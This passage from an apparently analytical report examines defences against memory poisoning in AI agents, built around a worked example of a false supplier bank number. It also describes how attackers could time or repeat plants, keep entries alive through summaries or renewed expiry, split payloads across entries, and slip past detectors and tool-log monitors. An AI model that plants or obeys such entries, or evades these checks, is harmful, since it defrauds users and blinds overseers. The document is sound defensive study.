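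| Memory | Poisoned documents read | People exposed if every write succeeds | Expected number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.65 × 0.42 × 200 ≈ 55 |
| One store per user | 1 | 1 | 0.65 × 0.42 ≈ 0.3 |
| One store per user | 200, one per user | 200 | 0.65 × 0.42 × 200 ≈ 55 |

The third row has the same average as the first, but the attacker must get the document in front of 200 assistants. A mass email might do that, as might one altered document in an index that all the assistants search. Outcomes also vary more with a shared memory, where the single write has a 35% chance of failing and affecting nobody, but affects about 84 people if it succeeds. With separate stores, a mass attack would almost certainly affect someone, and the company would have to find and remove about 130 separate entries.

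### What finer separation adds, and what it costs

A session boundary would stop the accounts attack if the software enforced it completely, because nothing saved in March would be available in April. But the agent would then have no long-term memory. Hu, Zhao and colleagues measured how this affects performance by testing four models with different amounts of memory. The table shows the four models' average scores out of 100.

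| Benchmark | No long-term memory | The user's own memory | The user's own memory plus shared procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench 2.0: deliveries, shops and travel | 7 | 22 | 24 |
| MemoryCode: coding over many sessions | 2 | 67 | 69 |
| Mind2Web: using websites | 36 | 43 | 46 |

The benchmarks exaggerate the loss for some kinds of work. MemoryCode tests whether a model follows instructions from earlier sessions, so a model with no memory is bound to fail. Most of the benefit comes from remembering the same user. Sharing memories between users adds only two or three points, so per-user stores lose little on tasks like these.

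The last column also shows that a company can share some memories between users without sharing all of them. ShareMem pools procedures but keeps each user's preferences private. A model rewrites each procedure, replacing personal details with instructions to look them up. Pooling users' preferences as well lowered the average score on both benchmarks that tested it.

If the model rewrites the procedure correctly, a supplier's account number should therefore stay out of ShareMem's common pool, but a harmful step could still get in. Hu, Zhao and colleagues measured usefulness and did not report any attacks on the pool.

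Project boundaries are a compromise, because they stop only some poisoned memories and make the user repeat anything that more than one project needs, such as a change of address. If the assistant read the supplier's document while working on an office move, and the company kept that project's memory apart from accounts payable, the false number would not turn up in April's payment. The boundary would make no difference if the assistant read the document as part of its accounts work. Project boundaries would probably help most where the software retrieves memories that have little to do with the task, as the similarity search did in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues.

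Software can also separate agents, or even the steps of a single task. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate isolation between tasks in the agents it studied. Their tools all put their results into the same context. The paper proposes giving each tool call only the data it needs.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested a related idea on a system where one model call chose the actions of several robots. An instruction planted in one robot's observations also affected a second robot in 60% to 100% of runs. Using a separate call for each robot stopped this spread, but each robot still obeyed instructions planted in its own observations. Some samples had only five runs.

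An accounts system could likewise use one agent to read documents and another, with its own memory, to make payments. The paying agent would never see any hidden commands in the supplier's document. But if the reading agent supplied the account number, the false number would still reach the paying agent as ordinary data. The separation would stop the fraud only if the paying agent took account numbers from a register that the reading agent couldn't change.

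## Expiry, deletion and rollback

Origin labels and isolation both have gaps, so some false entries will get into an agent's memory. These entries don't become harmless on their own. Louck's undefended agents were still vulnerable eight sessions after the poisoning. A company can limit the damage by deleting entries after a set time, even if nobody suspects them, or by undoing an attack once someone discovers it.

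### What the publishers mean

Publishers use words such as "expire" and "roll back" for several different controls:

- Fixed expiry: the software removes an entry a set time after the agent wrote it.
- Renewed expiry: the clock restarts each time the agent uses the entry.
- Trust decay: the entry stays, but its trust score falls with age until the software ignores it.
- Deletion on request: a person or program removes a particular entry.
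- Rollback: an operator restores the whole memory to an earlier snapshot, which is a saved copy of its contents.

The expiry rule in OWASP's nine mitigations, as Velida quotes it, doesn't specify whether using an entry resets its expiry time. OWASP also publishes a cheat sheet for developers. The sample code in Y-Security's copy, *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, gives every memory a 24-hour lifetime and limits the store to 100 entries. Both numbers are examples, and the written advice is just to set limits.

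In the sample, the time limit starts when the agent saves an entry, and reading the entry doesn't restart it. The limit applies to all entries, so a preference saved on Monday morning is unavailable by Tuesday afternoon, whether the user typed it or an attacker planted it.

The sample leaves some important decisions to the developer. It skips expired entries when the agent reads its memory, but doesn't show whether anything deletes them. It also doesn't show which entry is deleted when the store reaches its limit. If it's the oldest, an attacker who can trigger many saves could push out the user's genuine memories. A checksum protects each entry's text and owner but not its date, so someone who can edit the store could stop an entry from expiring by changing its date.

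In *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, the research organisation RAND recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory once it is no longer needed, rather than at a set age, so that the AI system can't retrieve it. RAND warns that the system might otherwise reuse dangerous queries, expose private data, or rely on tool outputs from earlier sessions.

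RAND doesn't mention memory poisoning, but its third reason applies to the accounts assistant, which got the false number from a tool in March. A rule that deletes unneeded memories would not remove that number, because the company still needs the supplier's bank details in April. Encrypting the entry would help only if the assistant could no longer decrypt it.

| Source | Expiry | Trust decay | Deletion | Rollback |
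|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's nine mitigations | Unverified memory, with no set period | Unverified and low-trust entries | Quarantine for suspected poison | Snapshots of memory |
| Cheat sheet copied by Y-Security | All entries, 24 hours after writing in the sample | None | General advice to enforce deletion policies | Rollback of an agent's operations |
| RAND | None | None | Purge memory that is no longer needed | None |
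| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Credentials and delegated tasks only | None for memories, though an agent's own trust score should fall if it behaves abnormally | None for memories | Return to known-good agent behaviour |
| Microsoft | Existing Microsoft 365 retention rules | None | Users and administrators can delete memories | None |

### How much a time limit helps

Suppose the accounts assistant pays a supplier once every 30 days, and it saves the false account number at a random point in that cycle. The next payment is equally likely to fall at any time in the following 30 days. If an entry lasts L days and the payments are T days apart, the chance that the entry is still there for the next payment is:

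P = min(L / T, 1)

| Lifetime of an entry | Chance it is there for the next payment | Average number of payments it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1/30, about 3% | 0.03 |
| 7 days | 7/30, about 23% | 0.23 |
| 30 days | 100% | 1 |
| 90 days | 100% | 3 |

These are upper limits, because the search might not return the entry and the model might not act on it. With the 90-day lifetime that Velida suggests for stored conversations, the false number would be available for three payments on average.

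Short lifetimes protect rare tasks much better than frequent ones. If the assistant paid the supplier every week, a seven-day lifetime would not prevent the first wrong payment. A false preference that affects every conversation could do harm within minutes.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker can't time the attack. An attacker who knows that the company pays its suppliers on the last day of the month could send the document the day before, so the false number would need to last only a day or so.

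An attacker could also plant the number more than once. With a seven-day lifetime, four documents sent a week apart would cover 28 days of a 30-day cycle and raise the chance from 23% to 93%. Expiry still makes the attack harder because one successful write is no longer enough and each new document gives the company another chance to notice something wrong. But if the altered document stays in the company's shared index, the assistant might read it again and recreate the entry without any more work from the attacker.

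The formula applies equally to genuine entries. With a seven-day lifetime, a correct account number saved at a random time would also be there for the next payment only 23% of the time. A time limit therefore removes the benefit of memory at the same rate as the risk.

### How an entry outlives its limit

Renewed expiry appeals to developers because it keeps the memories an agent uses and drops the rest. But if the software counts every retrieval as a use, harmless retrievals can keep a false entry in memory. Suppose the assistant saves the false number on day 0 with a seven-day lifetime, and the user asks about the supplier's deliveries every five days. Each search returns the number along with other facts about the supplier, which restarts the seven days. The number is still in memory when the payment comes due on day 30.

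The entry might be retrieved even without a related question, since Pulipaka and colleagues found that a similarity search can return such entries for unrelated tasks. If each retrieval reset the entry's expiry timer, an assistant that someone used every day would never delete the false entry.

Renewal can also happen by accident. Biotrackr, Velida's health-tracking assistant, stores each conversation as a single document and updates it when a new message arrives. If the database counted the 90 days from the latest update, a poisoned message in an active conversation would never expire.

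Even with a fixed limit, false information can outlast its original entry if the assistant copies it into a new one. On day 6, the assistant might write a summary of its dealings with the supplier that includes the false number. The original entry expires on day 7, but the summary is a new entry and lasts until day 13. If the assistant summarises its memory every six days, the number can survive indefinitely, though no single entry lasts more than a week. The same could happen during memory consolidation, which AWS warns developers not to leave unchecked.

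This risk applies to one of Velida's own suggestions, which is to reduce the influence of old messages by replacing those more than seven days old with a summary. The summariser might remove an injected command but would probably keep an account number because it looks useful.

To prevent this, the software can give a copied claim the expiry date of the original. If a claim draws on several entries, it should expire with the first of them, unless someone verifies it:

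expiry(q) ≤ min{expiry(o) : o ∈ supp(q)}

As in Xu and colleagues' rule for authority, q is a claim and supp(q) is the set of observations that support it. This rule also needs provenance records for individual claims; otherwise, one short-lived fact would make a whole summary expire early.

### Trust that fades with age

Trust decay is less abrupt than deletion. The only test of it covered here is by Sunil and colleagues, who added it to the shared health-record agent on which they had repeated the MINJA attack. Their defence gives each candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1 and stores it only if the score is high enough. The score falls as the entry ages, and the agent stops using the entry once the score drops below a threshold. The researchers predicted that the memory would gradually recover on its own as old poisoned entries lost influence.

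They tested the defence with 101 poisoned queries that tried to redirect one patient's records to another's, but neither run shows whether decay works.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate memories | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23 | 69 |
| Stored | 0 | 82 |
| Poisoned entries among those stored | 0 | 54 |
| Stored entries that the later trust check would exclude | – | 0 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the defence stored nothing, so there was nothing to decay. With Gemini, all 82 stored entries, 54 of them poisoned, had a perfect score of 1.0. The researchers checked retrieval straight after the attack, when the entries had barely aged, and found that a threshold of 0.5 would exclude none of them.

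The number of legitimate entries lost is also uncertain, because the researchers don't count them. They acknowledge that the GPT-4o-mini run rejected harmless entries, and they matched only two of the 23 rejections to poisoned queries, so most of the others were probably legitimate. If each poisoned query in the Gemini run produced at most one candidate, at least 50 of the 151 candidates were legitimate. The agent stored 28 legitimate entries, so it would have rejected at least 22.

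The scoring also compared the agent's answers with the dataset's correct answers, which a hospital wouldn't have, yet it still gave 54 poisoned entries full marks. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* notes that when scores depend on content, an attacker can earn high trust by sounding confident.

Waiting longer wouldn't fix this. Suppose an entry starts with trust t₀ and loses a fraction λ of its trust each day, and the agent ignores it below a threshold θ. The entry stays in use for this many days:

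a = ln(t₀ / θ) / λ

With Velida's settings (λ = 0.01 and θ = 0.5), Gemini's 54 poisoned entries and 28 legitimate ones would all drop out at the same age, about 69 days. If the software gave content from outside sources an initial score of 0.6, that content would last only about 18 days. Decay therefore preserves any distinction made by the initial score, and it can be useful when that score depends on the entry's source.

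### Undoing an attack

Rollback starts after someone discovers that the memory is wrong. In the accounts example, the assistant saved the false number in session 10 and made the payment in session 14. The company might learn of the fraud when the real supplier complains that it hasn't received its money. An investigator would then take three steps:

1. **Find the first bad write.** The investigator identifies the memory that supplied the account number and looks up when the assistant saved it, which leads to session 10.
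2. **Restore the state before it.** The last clean memory is M₉, the state after session 9. The investigator first sets aside a copy of the current memory, because restoring M₉ also discards everything genuine that the assistant learned from session 10 onwards.
3. **Trace and remove derived entries.** The investigator can bring back later entries from the copy, but must leave out any that depend on the false number, such as the record of the April payment. Other places may also hold copies, such as another agent's memory or a shared index, and restoring M₉ doesn't change those.

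A company could instead keep the current memory and delete only the false entry and everything derived from it. This loses less genuine information, but if the false entry replaced a correct account number, the investigator still needs the snapshot to recover it.

Late discovery makes either method harder. Suppose the assistant saves ten entries a day. An investigator who finds the false number the next day has about ten entries to check, but after 30 days there are about 300, and after six months about 1,800. There may also be no clean snapshot left. If the company keeps snapshots for 30 days and discovers the fraud on day 45, every remaining snapshot contains the false number.

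Provenance records reduce the work, because software can follow the links from the first bad entry to everything that depends on it. Without them, the investigator can search for the account number, but would miss anything from the attack that doesn't contain it, such as the entry "supplier's new bank details confirmed in March" or a skill with instructions to reuse the details from the last payment.

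Expiry can make this investigation harder. With a 24-hour lifetime, the original March entry would be gone by April, though a summary might still contain the number. If the software deleted the entry's provenance record too, nobody could connect the summary to the supplier's document. The company should keep a record of the entry's source, date and links for longer than the entry itself. This record doesn't have to include the entry's text, so it needn't conflict with RAND's advice to purge private data.

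A rollback also has to cover everything the attack changed. After the MemoryTrap attack, for instance, restoring only Claude Code's memory files would have left the attacker's script running before each request.

Some software already supports parts of this process. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a free tool that can take snapshots, roll back to them, and record the type of source an entry came from. An operator would still have to work out which snapshot is clean.

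The six agencies' advice on rollback concerns an agent's behaviour in general, not its memory. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rollback "when unpredictability is observed", but the accounts assistant behaves predictably, paying the account in its records every time. The agencies also recommend developing and testing procedures for recovering from a compromised agent. A company could include memory in those procedures and practise finding and removing a planted entry.

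Restoring M₉ stops the assistant from paying the attacker again in May, but none of these measures recovers the April payment. The company has to do that through its bank.

### Preferences that should last

The main objection to expiry is that people want agents to remember things. A user who has told an assistant about a food allergy or a preferred report format doesn't want to repeat it every week. The ASI06 co-lead, writing for OWASP, says that retaining context makes agents both useful and vulnerable. In tests by Hu, Zhao and colleagues, models scored much higher with memories from earlier sessions. A 24-hour limit would remove much of that benefit for anyone who returned to a project after a few days.

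The objection is convincing against giving all memory the same short lifetime, but weaker against OWASP's advice to expire only unverified memory. A developer could keep preferences that the user typed until the user changes them, and let content from documents and websites expire after a week. One of Velida's code samples works roughly this way. It stops using a message after 24 hours unless a person has verified it, but during those 24 hours it accepts the message's newness in place of verification.

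Lifetimes could also depend on how easily the agent can get the information again. If it loses a personal preference, only the user can supply it, and they have to state it again. The accounts assistant can look up a supplier's bank details in the company's register whenever it makes a payment, so it has little reason to remember them. If its copy expired quickly, it would have to use the register more often.

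Exempting preferences from expiry gives attackers a reason to disguise their content as preferences, as the attack in *Hidden in Memory* did. The exemption therefore has to depend on a provenance tag that the model can't write. Otherwise, a false brand preference could last for years.

An assistant could still learn preferences from other sources, such as a travel booking that suggests the user likes aisle seats. It could save each preference with a short lifetime, show the user where it came from and ask them to confirm it. If the user ignored the question, the entry would expire.

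## Checking entries before storage and reviewing them afterwards

There are four ways to check an agent's memory. A user can confirm a preference when asked, software can screen each entry before the agent stores it, a person can review the stored entries from time to time, and a security team can monitor what the agent does later. Each check gives different information, but none directly shows whether an entry is true.

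| Check | When it happens | What the reviewer can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated write screening | Before storage | The text of the entry, and its source if the software supplies it | Any independent evidence that the entry is true |
| User confirmation | Before storage | The proposed entry, often while the original document is still open | An independent record to compare it with |
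| Periodic review | Days or months later | A list or summary of what the agent remembers | The original conversation, and anything the summary omits |
| Monitoring of later behaviour | When the agent acts | The agent's tool calls and their results | Which memory led to the action, unless the software logs it |

### How Agent Memory Guard works

OWASP offers free software, Agent Memory Guard, as a reference implementation of its advice on memory poisoning. It sits between an agent and its memory store and screens everything the agent reads or writes. According to Help Net Security, which covered it in June 2026, it has these main parts:

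- Hashes: the guard computes a short code from each value that the developer has declared unchangeable, such as a user's ID. It can compute the code again later to find out whether the value has changed.
- Detectors: fixed rules look for typical prompt-injection phrases, passwords and personal data, changes to protected fields, and entries of unusual size.
- A policy file: the developer decides what should follow each finding. The guard can allow the entry, remove the sensitive part, quarantine the entry or block it.
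- Source classes: the guard distinguishes what the user typed from the agent's own reasoning and from tool results, so the developer can set stricter rules for some sources.
- Snapshots: an operator can use these saved copies to undo an attack.

The sample policy on the project's package page allows any entry that no rule catches. The supplier's false account number is short and contains no suspicious phrase, so the guard would probably let the accounts assistant save it. If the personal-data detector matched the number, the guard would also remove genuine account numbers.

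A developer could get more protection by listing suppliers' bank details as a protected field, which the guard would then block the assistant from changing. An attacker who has read the policy can't get round this rule by rewording the entry, because the guard checks the field's name and not its contents. But the rule works only if the agent keeps bank details in a separate field. Many agents save free text, and an account number in a general note about the supplier would not trigger the rule.

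#### The benchmark

The project tested the guard on 40 hand-picked attacks and 15 harmless samples. The guard caught 37 of the attacks (92.5%) and flagged none of the harmless samples. A typical check took 59 microseconds. Two of the three attacks it missed were secret keys slightly longer than the rule expected, and the third was a large entry just under the size limit.

These results don't apply to the accounts attack, because the 40 attacks have no category for plausible false facts. They consist of injected instructions, changes to protected fields, leaked secrets and oversized entries.

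The guard raised no false alarms, but this is also weak evidence because the test included only 15 harmless entries. A guard that wrongly flags 18% of harmless entries would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 15 ((1 − 0.18)¹⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the test can't rule out a false-alarm rate that would make the guard unusable.

The project's leader, Vaishnavi Gudur, describes the current rules as a first layer. Anyone can read the code, and an attacker can hide sensitive text from some detectors by encoding it or replacing letters with similar-looking ones. The project plans to test the guard against attackers who know its rules and to add machine-learning detection.

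### Why a hash accepts a false entry

A hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. Agent Memory Guard uses a standard function called SHA-256. Let e₀ be an entry when the agent saves it, and eₜ the same entry when the agent reads it later. The guard raises an alarm if

H(eₜ) ≠ H(e₀)

Suppose the developer has declared suppliers' account numbers unchangeable. If the memory holds the correct number and a hostile program replaces it with the attacker's, the two codes differ and the guard raises an alarm. In the accounts example, however, the number was already false when the assistant saved it in March. It hadn't changed by April, so the codes would match and the guard would raise no alarm.

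The hash could even hinder a correction. Because e₀ is the false entry, replacing the attacker's number with the real one changes the hash and triggers the guard's alarm. The developer therefore needs a way to verify a value before declaring it unchangeable.

A plain hash is weaker than a keyed code because anyone can compute a plain hash. An attacker who can edit both the entry and its hash can make them match.

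### Using a language model to screen entries

Fixed rules match known patterns, while a language model can consider what an entry means. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tests this kind of screening against attacks that arrive by email or calendar invitation. One attack email claims that a colleague's address has changed. Another introduces the attacker as a new colleague and asks the user to include her when sending contracts.

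The tests covered 16 attack scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models. With no defence, the agents stored about 98% of the attacks, which later changed the agents' behaviour about 60% of the time.

PromptArmor, an existing detector, caught 85% of the attacks phrased as commands when running on GPT-5.4-mini, but only 6% of those phrased as polite information. DataFilter, another existing detector, caught none of either kind.

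Torres and colleagues then built AM-Sentry, a defence with three policies for deciding what to save and an optional second screen that checks entries when the agent retrieves them. The most lenient policy saves any entry that a model predicts will be useful later. Attackers want their entries to look useful, and this policy admitted about 80% of the polite attacks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 97% with GPT-5.4-mini and nearly all of them with Gemini-2.5-Flash.

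#### A formula that lets facts through

In the intermediate policy, the model gives each entry four scores between 0 and 1: u for its usefulness, r for its reliability, o for the trustworthiness of its origin and t for its type. Ordinary software combines them:

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

The software saves the entry if its overall usefulness, U, is above 0.4 and its vulnerability score, V, is below 0.6. Instructions have a type score of 1.0, contact details 0.1 and facts 0.0.

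Suppose the supplier's document arrives in an untrusted email, so o is 0.2, and the model rates the account number as essential but unreliable, so u is 1.0 and r is 0. Then U is 0.6, which passes. If the model classes the number as contact details, V is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the model classes the number as a fact, V is zero whatever the origin, so the policy treats even a false fact from an untrusted sender as completely safe.

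This may help explain why the intermediate policy still admitted 70% to 84% of the polite attacks with Gemini and at least 71% with GPT-5.4-mini. Torres and colleagues acknowledge choosing the weights by intuition.

#### The strict policy

The strictest policy uses a seven-item checklist, including whether the entry contradicts other memories and whether anyone can verify it. The software rejects an entry outright if the model flags that it could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way, for instance by redirecting messages. A second model then checks for signs that the attacker's text misled the first.

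With this policy, the memory systems using GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek or Gemini stored 15% of the polite attacks on average. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, applied the checklist poorly and stored 77%. Adding the screen at retrieval reduced the share of attacks that affected behaviour to below 12% on average with the three stronger models and to 20% with Llama.

The agents' performance on useful work fell only slightly in most of the tests. The researchers gave the agents 32 emails and calendar events from a simulated working week, then asked them questions and set them tasks. With A-MEM as the memory system, the stronger models' scores for matching the correct answers fell by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agents chose the right tools about as often as before. Performance fell more with ExpeL, which stores records of past tasks, as the policies became stricter. Llama also did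 worse because it rejected many legitimate entries.

These results are more encouraging than those for fixed rules, but the test may understate how often a screen would reject genuine entries in an accounts department. All five published sample events from the working week come from inside the company, and the checklist gives colleagues a source score of 0.8, compared with 0.3 for clients. A genuine notice that a supplier has changed banks would come from outside and redirect payments, just as a forged one would, so a strict screen would probably reject both. That would be acceptable if the company updated suppliers' bank details some other way, but the assistant could no longer learn about the change from the notice.

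The attackers in these tests also knew nothing about the defence. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, one model's good results against a fixed attack largely disappeared once the attacker adapted. *DriftGuard* (2026) cites an attack called MemCollusion, which combines fragments spread across entries that look harmless individually. A screen that judges one entry at a time could approve them all.

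### A security vendor's scoring system

The security company Forcepoint proposes a simpler screen that adds up points for warning signs. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan describes a "memory risk engine" that would sit between the software that extracts memories and the memory store. The engine would reject high-scoring entries, quarantine them, or send them to the user.

| Signal | Points | The supplier's false account number |
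|---|---|---|
| Disreputable source | Not specified | Depends on how the company rates the document |
| Phrases such as "remember this" or "from now on" | 30 | 0, if the document just gives the number |
| Contact or vendor the company hasn't dealt with before | 30 | 0, because the company knows the supplier |
| Conflict with an existing memory | 40 | 40, if the assistant remembers the old number |
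| Change to a sensitive category, such as banking details | 20 | 20 |

The conflict rule is the most useful part for the accounts assistant. If the old number is in memory, the engine holds the new one until the user confirms it. But if the assistant has never saved this supplier's details, the new number may score only 20 points in total, and the proposal doesn't specify what score counts as high.

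Faizan includes a short demonstration program, explicitly not meant for real use, with its own scoring rules and a cut-off of 50 points. A note containing just "Supplier's account number" and some digits would score 25, because no user has confirmed it. This is below the cut-off, so the program would accept the note and present it to the user as "verified memory".

Forcepoint sells security products and has published no test results for the system, so the point values are suggestions. Its emphasis on sensitive categories and conflicts is still sensible, because both can draw attention to an entry with ordinary wording.

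### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when poisoned entries are rare. Suppose a screen catches 95% of poisoned entries and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If a company's agents save 10,000 entries and one is poisoned, the screen will flag about 100 harmless entries and at most one poisoned one.

If p is the share of entries that are poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

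dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

With these numbers it is about 0.9%. The table compares this with a better hypothetical screen and with two real detectors from the study by Dash and colleagues. The real detectors' detection rates are for attacks without telltale signs. Those rates come from screening incoming material, so they are only a rough guide to how the detectors would perform on memory entries.

| Screen | Poisoned entries caught | False-alarm rate | Harmless entries flagged per 10,000 | Share of flags that are correct |
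|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 95% | 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| Hypothetical, fewer false alarms | 95% | 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| PromptArmor | 43% | 1% | 100 | 0.4% |
| PIGuard after retraining | 47% | 5.3% | 530 | 0.09% |

A screen that detects 95% of poisoned entries could wrongly flag only about one harmless entry in 10,500 if half its flags are to be correct. A developer would need tens of thousands of harmless samples to measure a rate that low, and Agent Memory Guard's benchmark has 15.

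If 200 employees each had an assistant that saved ten entries a day, the assistants would produce 10,000 entries in a five-day week, and the first hypothetical screen would flag about 20 a day. One person could check that many, but might stop looking carefully after weeks of finding nothing. Blocking every flagged entry automatically would save this work but lose 1% of what the assistants legitimately learn. That loss might be tolerable when the entry records a preference, but less so when it records a customer's deadline.

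The company could instead separate entries by what they can affect. If only 50 of the week's 10,000 entries contain payment details, someone could check all 50 against the supplier register rather than rely on the detector to catch the false one. The detector could then screen the other 9,950, where a mistake would usually do less harm.

### Asking the user before saving

A user who sees a proposed memory during the conversation has an advantage over a later reviewer, because they may still have the supplier's document open and know whether they meant the assistant to keep anything from it. This helps most with false preferences, because users know which brands they prefer, and less with a supplier's account number, which few users would know by heart.

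Consumer assistants mostly don't ask users before storing an entry. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that only 4.64% followed a direct command from the user, while the system extracted the rest automatically. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reports a similar result: ChatGPT started 96% of entries without a detectable request. Neither study was about attacks, but both suggest that the lack of a user request would usually not make a false entry stand out.

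People may not notice when a system saves a memory. In *Ghost of the past* (2024), 30 of 40 participants were unaware when the system added a memory, and 28 were unaware when it used one. Products have changed since then, and a clearer notice might help.

If an agent skipped confirmation whenever the user seemed to have asked for a memory, it would let through the prompts from "Summarize with AI" buttons. Showing the user the full text of a proposed memory and asking for confirmation would give them a chance to refuse it.

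Asking the user about every entry would be tiresome at ten entries a day, and people might approve by habit, as they may with payments. Faizan's idea of asking when a new entry conflicts with an old one would reduce the number of questions. For payment details, the software should also ask when there is no old entry, because otherwise it would store an attacker's number without any check.

### Looking through stored entries

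A periodic review can catch entries that got past the first checks, but the number of entries to read varies widely. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella studied 12,112 entries from 766 users, an average of about 16 each, and found mostly ordinary preferences and details about work. A person could read 16 entries in a few minutes, but an accounts assistant that saved ten a day would have about 1,800 after six months.

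The reviewer may also have incomplete information. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the memory summary is a high-level view that can omit details. ChatGPT can also list sources below a response, such as a past chat or an email, but the list may not include everything that shaped the response. An older version of the feature keeps a list of separate memories, which is easier to audit than a summary that ChatGPT updates.

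Deleting a false memory can take several steps. OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and to remove the information from files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often, so a user who chose it might think a false entry was gone when its source was still there.

A poisoned entry can also look as though it came from the user. Microsoft warns that an assistant treats injected instructions as legitimate user preferences. A user reviewing the list months later may not remember whether they said something like "User prefers this supplier".

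#### Do people inspect their memories?

No published study appears to test whether people notice or correct poisoned entries in an agent's memory. The closest research is about privacy. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China. Some thought an assistant's memory lasted only for one conversation, and one was unsure whether the feature existed. Users with those beliefs would have little reason to look for false entries from earlier conversations.

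*AI Never Forgets* reports interviews with 20 users about ChatGPT's memory. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it had remembered about them. This suggests that many hadn't looked at their stored memories before, though 20 interviews can't show how common that is.

People do say they want control over what a system remembers. All 40 participants in *Ghost of the past* wanted to be able to edit, add or delete memories, and three deleted everything because of the risk. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of AI companion users, two participants discussed inspecting, changing or deleting memories. *What should AI forget?* (2026) asks people to rate the mental effort of managing what a system saves, but it studies information that users want the system to forget.

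Researchers could test whether users notice poisoned memories by planting one false entry among genuine ones, asking people to review the list, and varying whether they can see each entry's source. Until someone does this, a company can't assume that users will catch an attack just because they can open a "manage memories" page.

### Reviewing the supplier's account number

Even a diligent reviewer would have trouble recognizing the false entry in the accounts example, because its text is exactly what a supplier record should contain. The reviewer would have to rely on whatever other information is on the screen.

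| What the reviewer sees | What they can conclude |
|---|---|
| The account number alone | It has the right format |
| The number and a tag naming the supplier's document | Someone outside the company may have supplied it, so it needs checking |
| The number and the document itself | The assistant copied the number correctly |
| The number and the company's own supplier register | The two numbers differ, so the supplier has changed banks or someone is attempting fraud |
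| The supplier's answer when the company calls a phone number it already had | Whether the account belongs to the supplier |

Opening the original document may only make the reviewer more confident in the false number. The reviewer needs to check the number against a record the attacker couldn't change, and can use the source tag to decide when to do this.

### Watching what the agent does later

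The remaining option is to monitor the agent's behaviour for signs of an attack. This is difficult when each session looks normal. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical helpdesk agent that stores a hidden instruction from a PDF and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund six weeks later. A monitor that starts afresh with each session would have no evidence linking the two events.

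The University of Calgary researchers found a similar problem in simulations. They examined 2,614 multi-step attacks on agents with memory, covering four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. A backdoor trigger stays inactive until a particular request arrives. Slow drift changes the agent's behaviour gradually. In an article republished by Stuff, one of the researchers reports that both types could pass checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions.

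The risk didn't always rise steadily. An agent could seem more suspicious at one stage and less so at the next before the attack developed. A security team that investigated an odd response and then saw the agent behave normally might close the case too early. The researchers recommend testing agents over a whole sequence of interactions. The article supports this advice but gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how much such testing would improve detection.

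An agent's safety record can also go out of date. *Remembering More, Risking More* tested eight memory designs in office settings and found that the same agent's safety changed substantially as its memory accumulated. A company that approves an agent with an empty memory should therefore test it again after some months of use.

#### What tool logs can reveal

Many monitoring systems read the log of an agent's tool calls. Leong (2026) investigated whether such a log could expose attacks that make an agent send data to an attacker's address stored in its memory, in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*. When the agent could get the address only by calling a memory tool, the logs of all 289 successful attacks counted in the main tests showed a memory lookup before the agent sent the data.

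If the surrounding software inserts memories into the context automatically, the log may contain no lookup. In one comparison using GPT-4.1, the monitor flagged all 39 successful attacks when the agent called a memory tool and none of the 57 when the software retrieved the memory. This kind of monitor could therefore detect OpenClaw's memory searches but would miss the memories that HERMES loads automatically. Developers can fix this by logging automatic retrievals too.

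Even a complete log doesn't separate attacks from normal work. In tests on 13 models, 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions showed the same pattern of a lookup followed by a message. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alerts would be correct. A rule that checked for outside recipients flagged all 129 legitimate emails to people outside the company, and requiring both the pattern and an outside recipient still flagged 45% of them. Leong recommended the pattern as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but later withdrew the recommendation.

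The accounts assistant would cause the same difficulty, because it should look up the supplier's account and then make a payment every month. A monitor could more usefully raise an alert the first time a payment goes to a new account. Suppliers seldom change banks, so there should be far fewer alerts, and the company could delay each flagged payment until someone had checked the account number.

*DriftGuard* tries to measure how much each retrieved memory contributed to a change in the agent's behaviour. This could help an investigator who has noticed a wrong payment but doesn't know which of several memories caused it. It is less useful for deciding whether a payment is wrong, because a correct account number determines where the money goes just as much as a false one does.

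## Whether the controls go beyond established data-integrity practice

Most of the checks described so far would look familiar to anyone who has secured an accounts database. A sceptic could argue that guidance on agent memory only restates established practice:

1. Every recommended control has an older counterpart.
2. Those counterparts already apply to any store of data, including an agent's memory.
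3. The guidance therefore brings familiar protections to a new setting and adds no new protection.

The sceptic is mostly right about where the controls come from. But everyday integrity controls mainly detect unauthorised changes, so they can miss a false number that the accounts assistant had permission to save. Computer scientists developed rules for authorised but incorrect changes in the 1970s and 1980s, assuming that ordinary programs, not language models, would handle the data.

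### The older counterparts

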